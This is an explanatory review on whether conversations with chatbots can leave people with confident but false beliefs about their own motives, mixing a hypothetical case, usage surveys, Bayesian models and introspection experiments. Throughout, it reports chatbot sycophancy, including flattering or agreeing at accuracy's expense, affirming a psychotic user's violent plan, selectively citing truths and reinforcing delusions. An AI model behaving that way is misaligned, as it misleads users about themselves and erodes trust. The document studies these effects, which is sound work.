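# Can conversational AI implant false self-knowledge in the people it talks with?

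## What false self-knowledge is and how it could be shown

False self-knowledge is a sincere, confident but false belief about oneself. It can be about how patient one is or how much one drinks, but beliefs about motives are the hardest to check, such as why a person left a partner, why they still haven't done their tax return, or what they really want from a career. People have always formed such beliefs with help from friends, priests, therapists and horoscopes. Many now also form them in conversation with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few experiments have directly tested whether such a conversation can leave someone with a confident but false account of their own motives, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

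Suppose a woman named Nora resigned from an insurance firm in March. In June she still can't quite say why, so she asks a chatbot. It asks her some questions, and she mentions that her manager used to correct her reports in front of colleagues, that her father was hard to please, and that her commute had doubled since she moved flat. The chatbot then suggests that criticism at work may have made her feel as she did as a child, and that leaving was a way to stop being judged. This interpretation leaves out the commute, but it feels right to Nora. A week later she tells a friend, without mentioning the chatbot, that she quit because she can't bear being judged. That may well be true, but she may also have quit because of the commute.

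### Terms

A *motive* is what led a person to act or choose, whether or not the person can report it. Nora can look for hers in two ways. She can use *introspection*, which means attending to what comes to mind, for instance when she pictures the office. Or she can look at her behaviour as a colleague might and notice, say, that she began reading job advertisements the week after she moved. Introspection tends to feel better because it feels like seeing the cause directly. The *introspection illusion* is the mistaken sense of having directly seen the causes of one's own thoughts and actions through introspection.

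*Confabulation* means sincerely giving an explanation or memory that is not based on what happened. Neurologists use the word for patients with brain damage or dementia who describe events that never took place, and psychologists have extended it to healthy people who explain their own actions. In *choice blindness*, which experimenters can produce on purpose, a person fails to notice that they have received an option or answer they did not choose, and often gives reasons for choosing it.

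Several terms describe how outside information can affect what people believe or remember. *Suggestibility* is the readiness to accept information from a questioner or other source. The *misinformation effect* is a change in a person's memory of an event, caused by false information encountered afterwards. It would occur if the chatbot's summary described the manager as "shouting" and Nora later remembered shouting, when the manager had only made a correction. *Source monitoring* is judging where a thought or memory came from, such as whether the humiliation Nora now recalls comes from the meeting itself or from the reply she read in June. *False feedback* is untrue information presented to a person as a measurement or finding about them, such as an invented score on a personality test.

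People can also go along with a suggestion outwardly without believing it, which is *compliance*. *Internalisation* is coming to believe it.

Nora's evening is an example of *AI-guided self-reflection*, a conversation in which an AI system asks about, summarises or interprets a person's own feelings, choices or past. In an *elicitation interview*, which looks similar, a trained interviewer helps a person describe a past experience in detail without suggesting any content. An elicitation interviewer might have asked Nora what she was doing in the minutes before she wrote her resignation letter, but would not have been allowed to make the remark about her father and feeling judged.

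### How many people have such conversations

The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). In a May 2026 survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of US adults said they had used a language model in the past week.

How much of this is self-reflection depends on the unit, and counted by message the share is small. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still nearly 50 million. Santa Clara University's *Can AI really care?* claims that therapy and companionship were the most common reason Americans used ChatGPT in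 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.9% figure. The message count is the better guide to volume.

The share is larger when counted by conversation, and it is growing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about 202,590 conversations up to February 2026. Conversations in which users mainly shared emotions, statements or reflections rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth in every country. For individual users, this share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The category is broad. A narrower topic, self-reflection and emotional conversation, made up 5.5% of the Brazilian conversations and did not reach the top fifteen topics in the other countries. The participants were online gig workers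 who were paid for their data, so these figures don't describe whole countries. One of the two researchers also read 400 conversations from the broader category in full and found that nearly all contained a request about what the user had disclosed, as Nora's conversation does.

The best recent per-person figures come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey of Americans conducted in May 2026. It classes 27% of adult internet users as "companion users", a broad label that includes people who use AI only for entertainment. Of these companion users, 38% had sought personal advice from AI in the past six months and 32% had discussed their feelings with it. At some point, 26% had used AI for problems in their work relationships, and 21% had used it to explore identity and self-worth. That last group is about 6% of online American adults.

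The share of Claude conversations that seek personal guidance also happens to be about 6%, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, counted questions about what a person should do, such as whether to take a job. Nora's question is about something she has already done, and none of these sources counts such questions separately. The figures therefore indicate only how often people bring personal matters to chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to be longer than requests for a translation or an image, which leaves more turns in which a suggestion can be introduced and repeated.

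### Where the reply comes from

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program whose developers have adjusted billions of internal numbers until it predicts well how text will continue. To reply, the model computes from the conversation so far which words or fragments of words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The reply Nora reads therefore draws on general patterns in how people write about managers, fathers and resignations, and on what she has typed. A stronger model will interpret her account more shrewdly, but it has no other information about her last months at the firm unless she gives it access to her email or diary.

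Some users see it differently. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which Rainie directs, quoted one respondent who trusted AI "because he's completely aware of who I am." Santa Clara University reports that the psychologist Xiaochen Luo and the computer scientist Smita Ghosh analysed Reddit posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and found many users who thought it less prone to bias and error than a professional.

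After training a model to predict text, developers collect human judgements, typically by asking people to pick the better of two replies, and train the model to produce more replies of the preferred kind. People often prefer replies that take their side, so this training can reward agreement as well as accuracy and clarity. The result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

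Anthropic used an automatic classifier on roughly 38,000 guidance conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude, twice the rate when they didn't. The company gives an example of a sycophantic reply on a subject close to Nora's, in which someone is told that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call." These rates are specific to the models studied. In a test built from conversations that had previously gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor on relationship questions.

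### Five tests for a clear case

As it stands, Nora's story does not show that a chatbot implanted anything. A clear case would have to pass five tests.

1. The belief is false, and evidence independent of the person's own report shows it.
2. The conversation caused the belief.
3. The person believes it sincerely.
4. The person is confident of it.
5. The belief lasts.

To establish causation, a researcher needs to know what Nora thought before she opened the chatbot, and what people like her think after a similar conversation without the suggestion. The cleanest way to make this comparison is to randomly assign people to a conversation with or without the suggestion. Chat logs don't provide that comparison, and Anthropic says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

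Testing sincerity means distinguishing internalisation from compliance. Nora might type "yes, that's it" because the reply was kind, or because it was late. What she tells a friend a week later is better evidence, and what she tells a stranger who asks in different words, without the chatbot present, is better still. Acting on a chatbot's advice doesn't prove that she believes it, because people often act on advice they only half believe. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), by the Korean journalist 김 (2026), reports a survey of 1,110 young job-seekers in which 70% had confided in AI and 76% of those had acted on its advice, but these figures don't show how many had internalised what it told them.

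Confidence and duration are easier to measure. Nora can rate how sure she is from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after it and again some weeks later. If she says "Perhaps that was part of it" and rates her confidence at 40, she is only considering a hypothesis. There is no agreed minimum for how long a belief must last, but a measurement taken after ten minutes, a convenient gap in a laboratory session, is weak evidence of what someone will believe about a resignation a year later.

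Falsity is the hardest part to show. Nobody recorded Nora's motive in March, and her own report cannot settle the matter because it is what is being tested. Her friends are guessing from the same behaviour, often after hearing her explanation. There may be no friend to ask, since 39% of companion users in a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center had told AI things they would not tell other people. A decisive check would mean rerunning the spring with the old commute to see whether she still resigns, which is impossible. Motives can also be mixed. If the manager and the commute both contributed to her decision, then "I quit because I can't bear being judged" is incomplete, and an incomplete explanation is much harder to prove wrong than a false one.

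A document can sometimes show that an explanation is wrong. If Nora's files held a resignation letter drafted in January, and the manager had joined the firm in February, the manager's remarks could not have prompted the decision. But such evidence turns up by luck, and it usually rules out one explanation without establishing another. Researchers can also create a cause themselves by changing one feature of a situation for a random half of a group. If choices shift and hardly anyone mentions that feature, the group's explanations have left out a real cause, although it remains uncertain which individuals it influenced.

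False self-knowledge is much easier to show when it concerns a recorded choice or a filmed event. If an experimenter wrote down that a person picked the left-hand photograph, that person's belief "I picked the right-hand one" is false, and anyone can check it against the record. Choice blindness experiments and experiments on AI and memory rely on such records. But the records cover only what people chose or saw. Why people acted has to be inferred, so much of the evidence about chatbots and motives is indirect.

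### Three outcomes that look alike

At least three histories could explain why Nora ends up saying, "I quit because I can't bear being judged." If she quit because of the commute and had never thought of the resignation as being about judgment, the conversation may have implanted a new false belief. It may have strengthened a false belief she already held, from a suspicion to a certainty. Or it may have helped her notice something true. Her words, confidence and relief could be identical in all three cases. Telling them apart requires a record of what she believed before June and some outside evidence about what happened in March.

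Sycophancy is more likely to strengthen a belief the user already holds than to implant a new one. A model that agrees too readily repeats the user's own view with added authority. To implant a belief, the model must introduce something the user did not bring to the conversation, which it can do even while disagreeing. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. By Anthropic's measure, the Opus 4.7 reply is better, but it also interprets the person more than the older model's reply did.

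Real accounts are as hard to classify as Nora's. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. One of them, Isabel, described to ChatGPT a family with a narcissistic father, a mother with borderline personality disorder and one daughter who was the "golden child", and asked what the other child would be. It replied that she would be the scapegoat. "So I am the scapegoat," Isabel told the interviewers, and said that the exchange had freed her from guilt. The chatbot supplied the label, but Isabel supplied the diagnoses and the idea of family roles, so this looks at least as much like strengthening a belief as implanting one. No one else's account of the family is on record, so we can't check whether the label is true. Another participant, Sandro, found that his chatbot "will never challenge you".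 Linda's did challenge her. It told her that she had become quite cynical, which shocked her, but after reflection she decided it was right. She may have recognised something true about herself, but she would have described the moment in the same way if the remark had been wrong and she had accepted it anyway.

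## Theory: how a conversation could produce a false belief about a motive

A chatbot could give Nora a false belief about her own motive in five steps, each of which is ordinary and could fail. The June conversation, described here in more detail, contains all five.

Nora has mentioned her manager, her father and her commute. "It sounds as if being corrected in public took you back to never being good enough at home," the chatbot replies. "Could leaving have been a way to stop being judged?" Nora thinks about this, remembers an afternoon when she rewrote a short email to the manager four times, and tells the chatbot. "That fits the same pattern," it answers. "You were protecting yourself from judgment, and leaving was the last step." By the time she talks to her friend, she feels that she has worked it out herself.

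1. Nora has no clear record of the cause. If people could simply look up their motives, she would reject a wrong suggestion at once. Whether they can is the subject of "Experiments on how well people know their own reasons".
2. The chatbot offers a motive. Here it uses a leading question, but a label such as "people-pleaser" would do, and so would a summary that keeps the father and drops the commute. A summary is the hardest to notice, because every statement in it can be true. The evidence on labels is in "Experiments in which tests and machines tell people who they are", and the evidence on leading questions is in "Experiments on suggestion, AI and memory".
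3. Nora finds supporting memories and reasons. She searches for times when she felt judged, and almost anyone who has had a job can find some. She doesn't search for bad mornings on the way to work. "Experiments that misreport people's own choices to them" covers how readily people find reasons for something they never chose.
4. The chatbot affirms what she has found and restates it. The email comes back to her as part of a "pattern". Sycophancy makes this step likelier, and the tests of it are in "Experiments on AI advice and AI-guided self-reflection".
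5. Nora forgets where the idea came from and treats it as her own discovery. This is a failure of source monitoring, which "Experiments on suggestion, AI and memory" also covers.

A friend or a therapist could take Nora through the same steps. A chatbot may differ mainly in the fourth, because it will keep affirming for as many rounds as she likes. The fifth step, forgetting that the chatbot proposed the motive, isn't strictly necessary, since Nora could remember this and believe in the motive anyway. But forgetting removes a reason for doubt, and it lets her bring the idea back to the chatbot in July as her own and mistake its agreement for a second opinion.

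### What three agreements are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far the chatbot's agreement ought to move Nora. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the motive is real ÷ chance of agreement if it is not)

Suppose Nora first gives the judgment motive a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that the chatbot is four times likelier to agree if the motive is real, and she treats each agreement as independent evidence. Each agreement then multiplies her odds by four, so the probability rises to 0.5 after the first, 0.8 after the second, and 0.94 after the third.

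Suppose the chatbot agrees whatever the truth is. The two chances are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4 however often it agrees. If Nora knows this, she has no reason to become more or less confident in the motive, because she would have read the same three replies if she had quit over the commute.

Many cases lie in between. A chatbot might agree automatically half the time and otherwise judge as well as Nora supposes, agreeing with 80% of real motives and 20% of false ones. It would then agree with 90% of real motives and 60% of false ones, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4. Or its first reply might be as informative as she thinks, while the later ones only repeat it.

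| Agreements so far | What Nora believes | Justified if half the agreement is automatic | Justified if later replies repeat the first | Justified if all agreement is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Repetition is a worry here because the chatbot's only information about Nora is what she has typed. She might learn something from its first reply about how often people with her history leave jobs for this reason. Its third reply is based on the same account, plus her growing enthusiasm for the idea.

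Nora can also make this mistake without help. She counted the rewritten email as support because a person who fears judgment would rewrite an email. But a person who is merely sick of a long commute might also take care over an email to a critical manager. If the memory is about equally likely under both explanations, it should hardly change how much she believes either one.

### Models of users and agreeable chatbots

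Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated whole conversations on this principle. The user and chatbot discuss a yes-or-no fact, and the user starts out thinking both answers equally likely. In each round she voices one answer, choosing it with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π it replies sycophantically, saying whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, but a "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99%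 sure of the false answer.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of all conversations. An early accident grows because when the user voices one side by chance, the reply supports it, which makes her a little more likely to voice it again. Each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, so a lead of twelve replies for the false side is enough to take her past 99%.

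Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. When they restricted the chatbot to true statements, it misled fewer naive users, but it could still pick the truths that suited them. They also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. She was misled far less often. When π was high, she noticed the sycophancy and her belief stayed near 0.5, much as Nora's should stay at 0.2. She remained at risk when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, where the replies were informative often enough to be worth heeding. For her, a chatbot that selected truths was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

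The truthful but selective chatbot is the closest match to Nora's, which invented no events but left out the commute. Otherwise, the model fits her case badly. Its chatbot has new evidence about the world in every round, while Nora's has only her memories. The simulated user also always voices the opinion first, so the model covers the affirmation but not the initial suggestion.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. Its chatbot offers examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has stated, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users stays the same, while each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis she stated. Suppose a hundred women in Nora's position each give the judgment motive a probability of 0.2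 and the commute 0.8. About twenty suggest judgment to the chatbot and eighty suggest the commute. Afterwards, twenty are nearly certain that they fled judgment, eighty are nearly certain that the commute was the reason, and the average probability given to judgment is still 0.2. Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people guessing a number rule, which is very different from explaining one's own motives. People who used an unmodified chatbot became more confident, but few found the rule.

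A chatbot that proposed the motive itself should have a different effect. If it suggested judgment to all hundred women and then supplied matching examples, all hundred would drift the same way and the average would rise. Researchers can look for this difference, because sycophancy alone should push people further towards the explanation they already leaned towards, while suggestion should pull them towards the explanations the chatbot tends to propose.

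*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also contains a formal model, in which users who know the average level of sycophancy discount it correctly on average, while those who underestimate it give agreement too much weight. This is compatible with the less hopeful-sounding result for informed users in Chandra and colleagues, because a person can be right on average over many conversations and still finish a few of them 99% sure of something false.

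Training on human preferences may not be the only reason chatbots affirm users. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy includes telling users what they already believe, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. It is unclear how far this applies to answers about users' motives, because users can hardly check those at all. Some users also like agreement. After a backlash against a less sycophantic ChatGPT model in August 2025, OpenAI said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier", according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*.

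### The feedback loop

The Bayesian models track changes in the user's belief. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that the chatbot's replies change too. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Once Nora has written "I suppose I've always been afraid of being judged", that sentence shapes the chatbot's next reply, which sounds more certain than the last, and she then answers with more certainty herself. Her confirmation bias (giving extra weight to whatever fits an existing belief) sustains this loop, and so does treating the chatbot as someone who understands her. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest danger for people with mental illness, but they think subtler versions are likely in the general population.

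Their own evidence is a simulation without human participants. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user whose team had not invited them to lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45). The researchers had assigned each chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, so part of the effect came from their instructions. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

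Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. They estimated how strongly each party's delusional messages predicted later ones by the same party and by the other. A model with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. However, the strongest influence over time was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds, on average, that it would produce another, while they raised the user's odds by about half.

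If something similar holds for motives, a chatbot that has once proposed "judgment" may keep returning to it because its replies tend to stay consistent with its earlier text, whether or not Nora wants to hear it. Making the chatbot less flattering would then not be enough to prevent this. But the study is weak evidence about Nora, because it concerned extreme beliefs, often that the chatbot was sentient, in people who mostly came from a support group for those who felt harmed by AI. The researchers also ran no experiment, which they judged would be unethical, so an unmeasured cause could explain the pattern.

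The loop also better explains how a belief grows than how it starts, because a feedback loop needs something to amplify. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of proposed mechanisms, cites a typology of delusion cases that separates chatbots that act as a catalyst for a new delusion from those that amplify an existing one. This is close to the distinction between implanting a belief and strengthening one.

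### Osler on hallucinating "with" AI

The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks a person can hallucinate with a chatbot, rather than merely receive its errors. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), which *Philosophy & Technology* published in 2026, starts from the theory of distributed cognition, on which thinking can be spread across a person and the tools or people they rely on. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler gives Otto a chatbot instead. It adds a non-existent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to his favourite places in New York, and he sets off across Manhattan to find it. For Osler, the false memory belongs to Otto and the chatbot together.

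In other cases the person brings the error and the chatbot sustains it. Osler's main example is a man with psychosis whose companion chatbot affirmed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but the argument extends to ordinary stories about oneself. People form these stories in conversation, where a partner's questions draw attention to some parts of an experience and let others fade. Osler suggests that users can unwittingly get a chatbot to confirm that they were the wronged partner in a break-up by choosing what to disclose. A chatbot is persuasive in this role because it stores and organises thoughts, like the notebook, and also feels like another person who confirms the user's account.

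A chatbot has to build on Nora's account, while a friend who confirms her story may have met her manager. Osler imagines a user asking Claude how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts that the vault exists and suggests a lawyer. Osler thinks better fact-checking would not solve this, because much of private life is unrecorded and is a matter of interpretation anyway.

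This is a philosophical argument with no new data. It is useful here mainly as a caution about distinguishing between implanting a belief and strengthening one. Nora brought up the manager and the father, the chatbot linked them, and neither Nora nor the chatbot had the whole idea beforehand. But whether she would have reached the same belief without the chatbot is still a factual question. Osler notes that readers can reject distributed cognition and still accept the practical concern.

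### Rival views

Users may go along with what a chatbot says about their motives without believing it. The chat logs can't rule this out, because Mehta and colleagues labelled what people wrote and did not measure what they believed. Some users also distrust an agreeable chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users who noticed the flattery discounted it, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One of those who discounted it compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

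People may also resist claims that do not fit. Suppose the chatbot had proposed that Nora quit because she was in love with her manager, and she gave this a probability of 0.01. Even if she overrated three agreements as before, she would reach only 0.39. Batista and Griffiths similarly note that deep-seated political and social beliefs may be harder to shift than a guess about numbers, although they add that chatbots may be even more agreeable on such subjects. This resistance would protect Nora from absurd suggestions but do little against a false one that fits her memories, which is the kind a capable model is most likely to make. It would also make the motives people accept more likely to be true than the average suggestion, so counting accepted suggestions would overstate the harm.

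The last rival view is that a suggested motive can become true because the person adopts it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review that draws on Osler, describes identity as a life story that people build with outside help, such as diaries and photos. If that is right, a chatbot that helps to write the story also helps to make the person who they are. This is persuasive for present and future motives. Someone who asks what they really want from a career may have no settled answer yet, and they can come to want something by adopting it as their answer. The view fails for past actions, because nothing Nora decides in June can change why she resigned in March. She may turn down jobs with close supervision all autumn because she now believes she can't bear being judged, and by Christmas that may be true of her. If she quit over the commute, it is still the wrong explanation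 of her resignation, though her friends will take her new caution as proof that it was right.

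## Experiments on how well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know their own motives. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people mostly guess at their reasons. In 2025 Adam Morris and colleagues found that people can report surprisingly accurately how they made a series of choices. Both conclusions may be right, because the researchers asked people about very different causes.

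### Stockings, cords and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had played a part, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers found this by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people's choices with smells.

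People can also credit a cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. Most people missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier then casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Before that hint, some had watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirling and said the swinging cord had not helped.

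Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge which causes are plausible, using theories of behaviour that they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting a memory of what happened in their minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked only that no one he strongly disliked was there.

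Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected her ratings. Because different readers saw different versions, the researchers could calculate each detail's actual average effect. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect someone.

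For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They proposed that a report should count as introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

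That is a good standard, but this experiment applied it weakly. Each correlation compares only five pairs of group averages, so it is imprecise, and an average can't show whether individual readers knew what had swayed them. If the theory is still right, Nora answers "Why did I resign?" partly by answering "Why do people resign?" A chatbot trained on people's writing can give the same kind of answer, and it would sound right to her because it draws on beliefs she already holds about why people resign.

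### Objections to the stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies didn't prove that people could never be accurate. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the results could reflect demand characteristics, which are cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects.

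Another objection is that position may not have been the shoppers' reason. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suppose that a shopper looks from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the last. If all the pairs are identical, she ends up with the right-most one. Position affected only the order in which she looked, and "quality" is an honest description of what she compared. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

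This is a good reply to the claim that the shoppers were unaware of their own decision rule, because nobody asked them about such a rule. But they were still wrong about the stockings, since the pair they called the best was no better than the others. The test was also unusually harsh, because the stockings were identical and the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that introspection is properly about the process of deciding, and that sceptics have wrongly tested whether people know what caused that process. It also says sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. Even if this defence of introspection succeeds, it doesn't help Nora much, because she wants to know what caused her resignation three months ago and so has to look back and reason.

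Newell and Shanks also question older evidence that experts don't know how they weigh information. In one study, 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, and their answers correlated only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their decisions. But people may recognise their own weights better than they can state them. Ten months after doctors had made decisions about patients, Harries and colleagues showed them 12 bar charts of the weights that different doctors had given to facts about the patients. When asked to pick the three charts closest to their own approach, 48% of the doctors included their own, compared with 25% expected by chance. By analogy, Nora's sense of "yes, that's it" may carry some information, but about half of the doctors missed their own chart.

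### Why a wrong reason can feel certain

Emily Pronin, the psychologist who coined the term "introspection illusion", uses it to describe how people give great weight to their own introspections but little to other people's, and judge others by their behaviour while overlooking their own.

In one experiment, Pronin and Matthew Kugler recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected an answer they had given. The speakers tended to persuade themselves that they were unbiased. Observers who listened to the recordings were not persuaded, although they had heard much of the evidence the speakers relied on. This shows that people trust their own introspections more than others do. It doesn't show which speakers were wrong, and judging whether you were biased is different from explaining an action such as a resignation.

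Nora may treat a colleague's theory about her as an opinion, but once she has searched her memory and felt the theory fit, she may treat it as something she has seen for herself. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel most certain of their reasons when the possible causes are few, easy to bring to mind and plausible, whether or not those causes had any influence. They offered this as a prediction to test, and supported it mainly by inviting readers to introspect. Nora fits these conditions after her conversation with the chatbot, because she has one prominent and plausible cause in mind.

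### Asking "why" can change the answer

Asking people for their reasons can affect them even if the questioner doesn't suggest any. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

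Of the students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 of 21 (95%) took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had. About 25 days later, a caller asked the students questions such as whether the poster was on their wall and how much money they would sell it for. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by about half a standard deviation.

Wilson and colleagues think that students found it hard to put the appeal of the paintings into words but easy to praise a funny cat. Students listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. They then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and their later ratings correlated 0.93 with it. As the reasons faded from memory, their usual taste seems to have returned. This last step is tentative, because the caller reached only six students who had analysed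 their reasons and taken a humorous poster.

The change looks more like internalisation than compliance. The experimenter had told the students they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the students rated the posters anonymously and chose one while alone. They probably felt no less sure, since earlier studies by Wilson's group had found that analysing reasons doesn't lower people's confidence in their preferences.

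In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had found similar effects with strawberry jam and university courses. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, so the later study measured satisfaction.

Wilson's group had also asked people in steady relationships to rate how well adjusted the relationship was. Some first listed the reasons for their feelings about their partner. Their ratings predicted much less accurately than the other participants' ratings whether the couple would still be together six months later.

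The effect seems weaker in people who know the subject well, and attending to a feeling without explaining it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way. The effect should also be weak for something like a can opener, where the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. Longer reflection might help, although people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

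These studies are about what people like or feel, so they are most relevant to questions like "What do I really want from a career?" They show that a chatbot could shift someone's answer by asking for reasons, without flattery or a leading question. They also suggest that the shift may wear off within weeks. It might last longer if the chatbot kept bringing up the same reasons, but these experiments didn't test that.

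### Evidence that people do know their reasons

The strongest evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 US adults. In three of these, participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes. Two of the three used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes into a choice.

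To check these reports, the researchers worked out the weights from the choices themselves. The standard model of such a choice scores an option on each attribute, multiplies each score by the weight of that attribute, and adds up the results:

value of a home = (weight of size × its size score) + (weight of kitchen × its kitchen score) + …

Suppose Nora gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Home A is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her and home B is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555, so she should choose A. Someone who cared mainly about kitchens would choose B. We can learn little about Nora's weights from one choice, but after 100 choices a computer can find the weights that best account for them all.

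People also take shortcuts. They may base their choice on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices, and used simulated choosers to check that the procedure could recover the correct weights. Only 40% of these participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated people's self-awareness.

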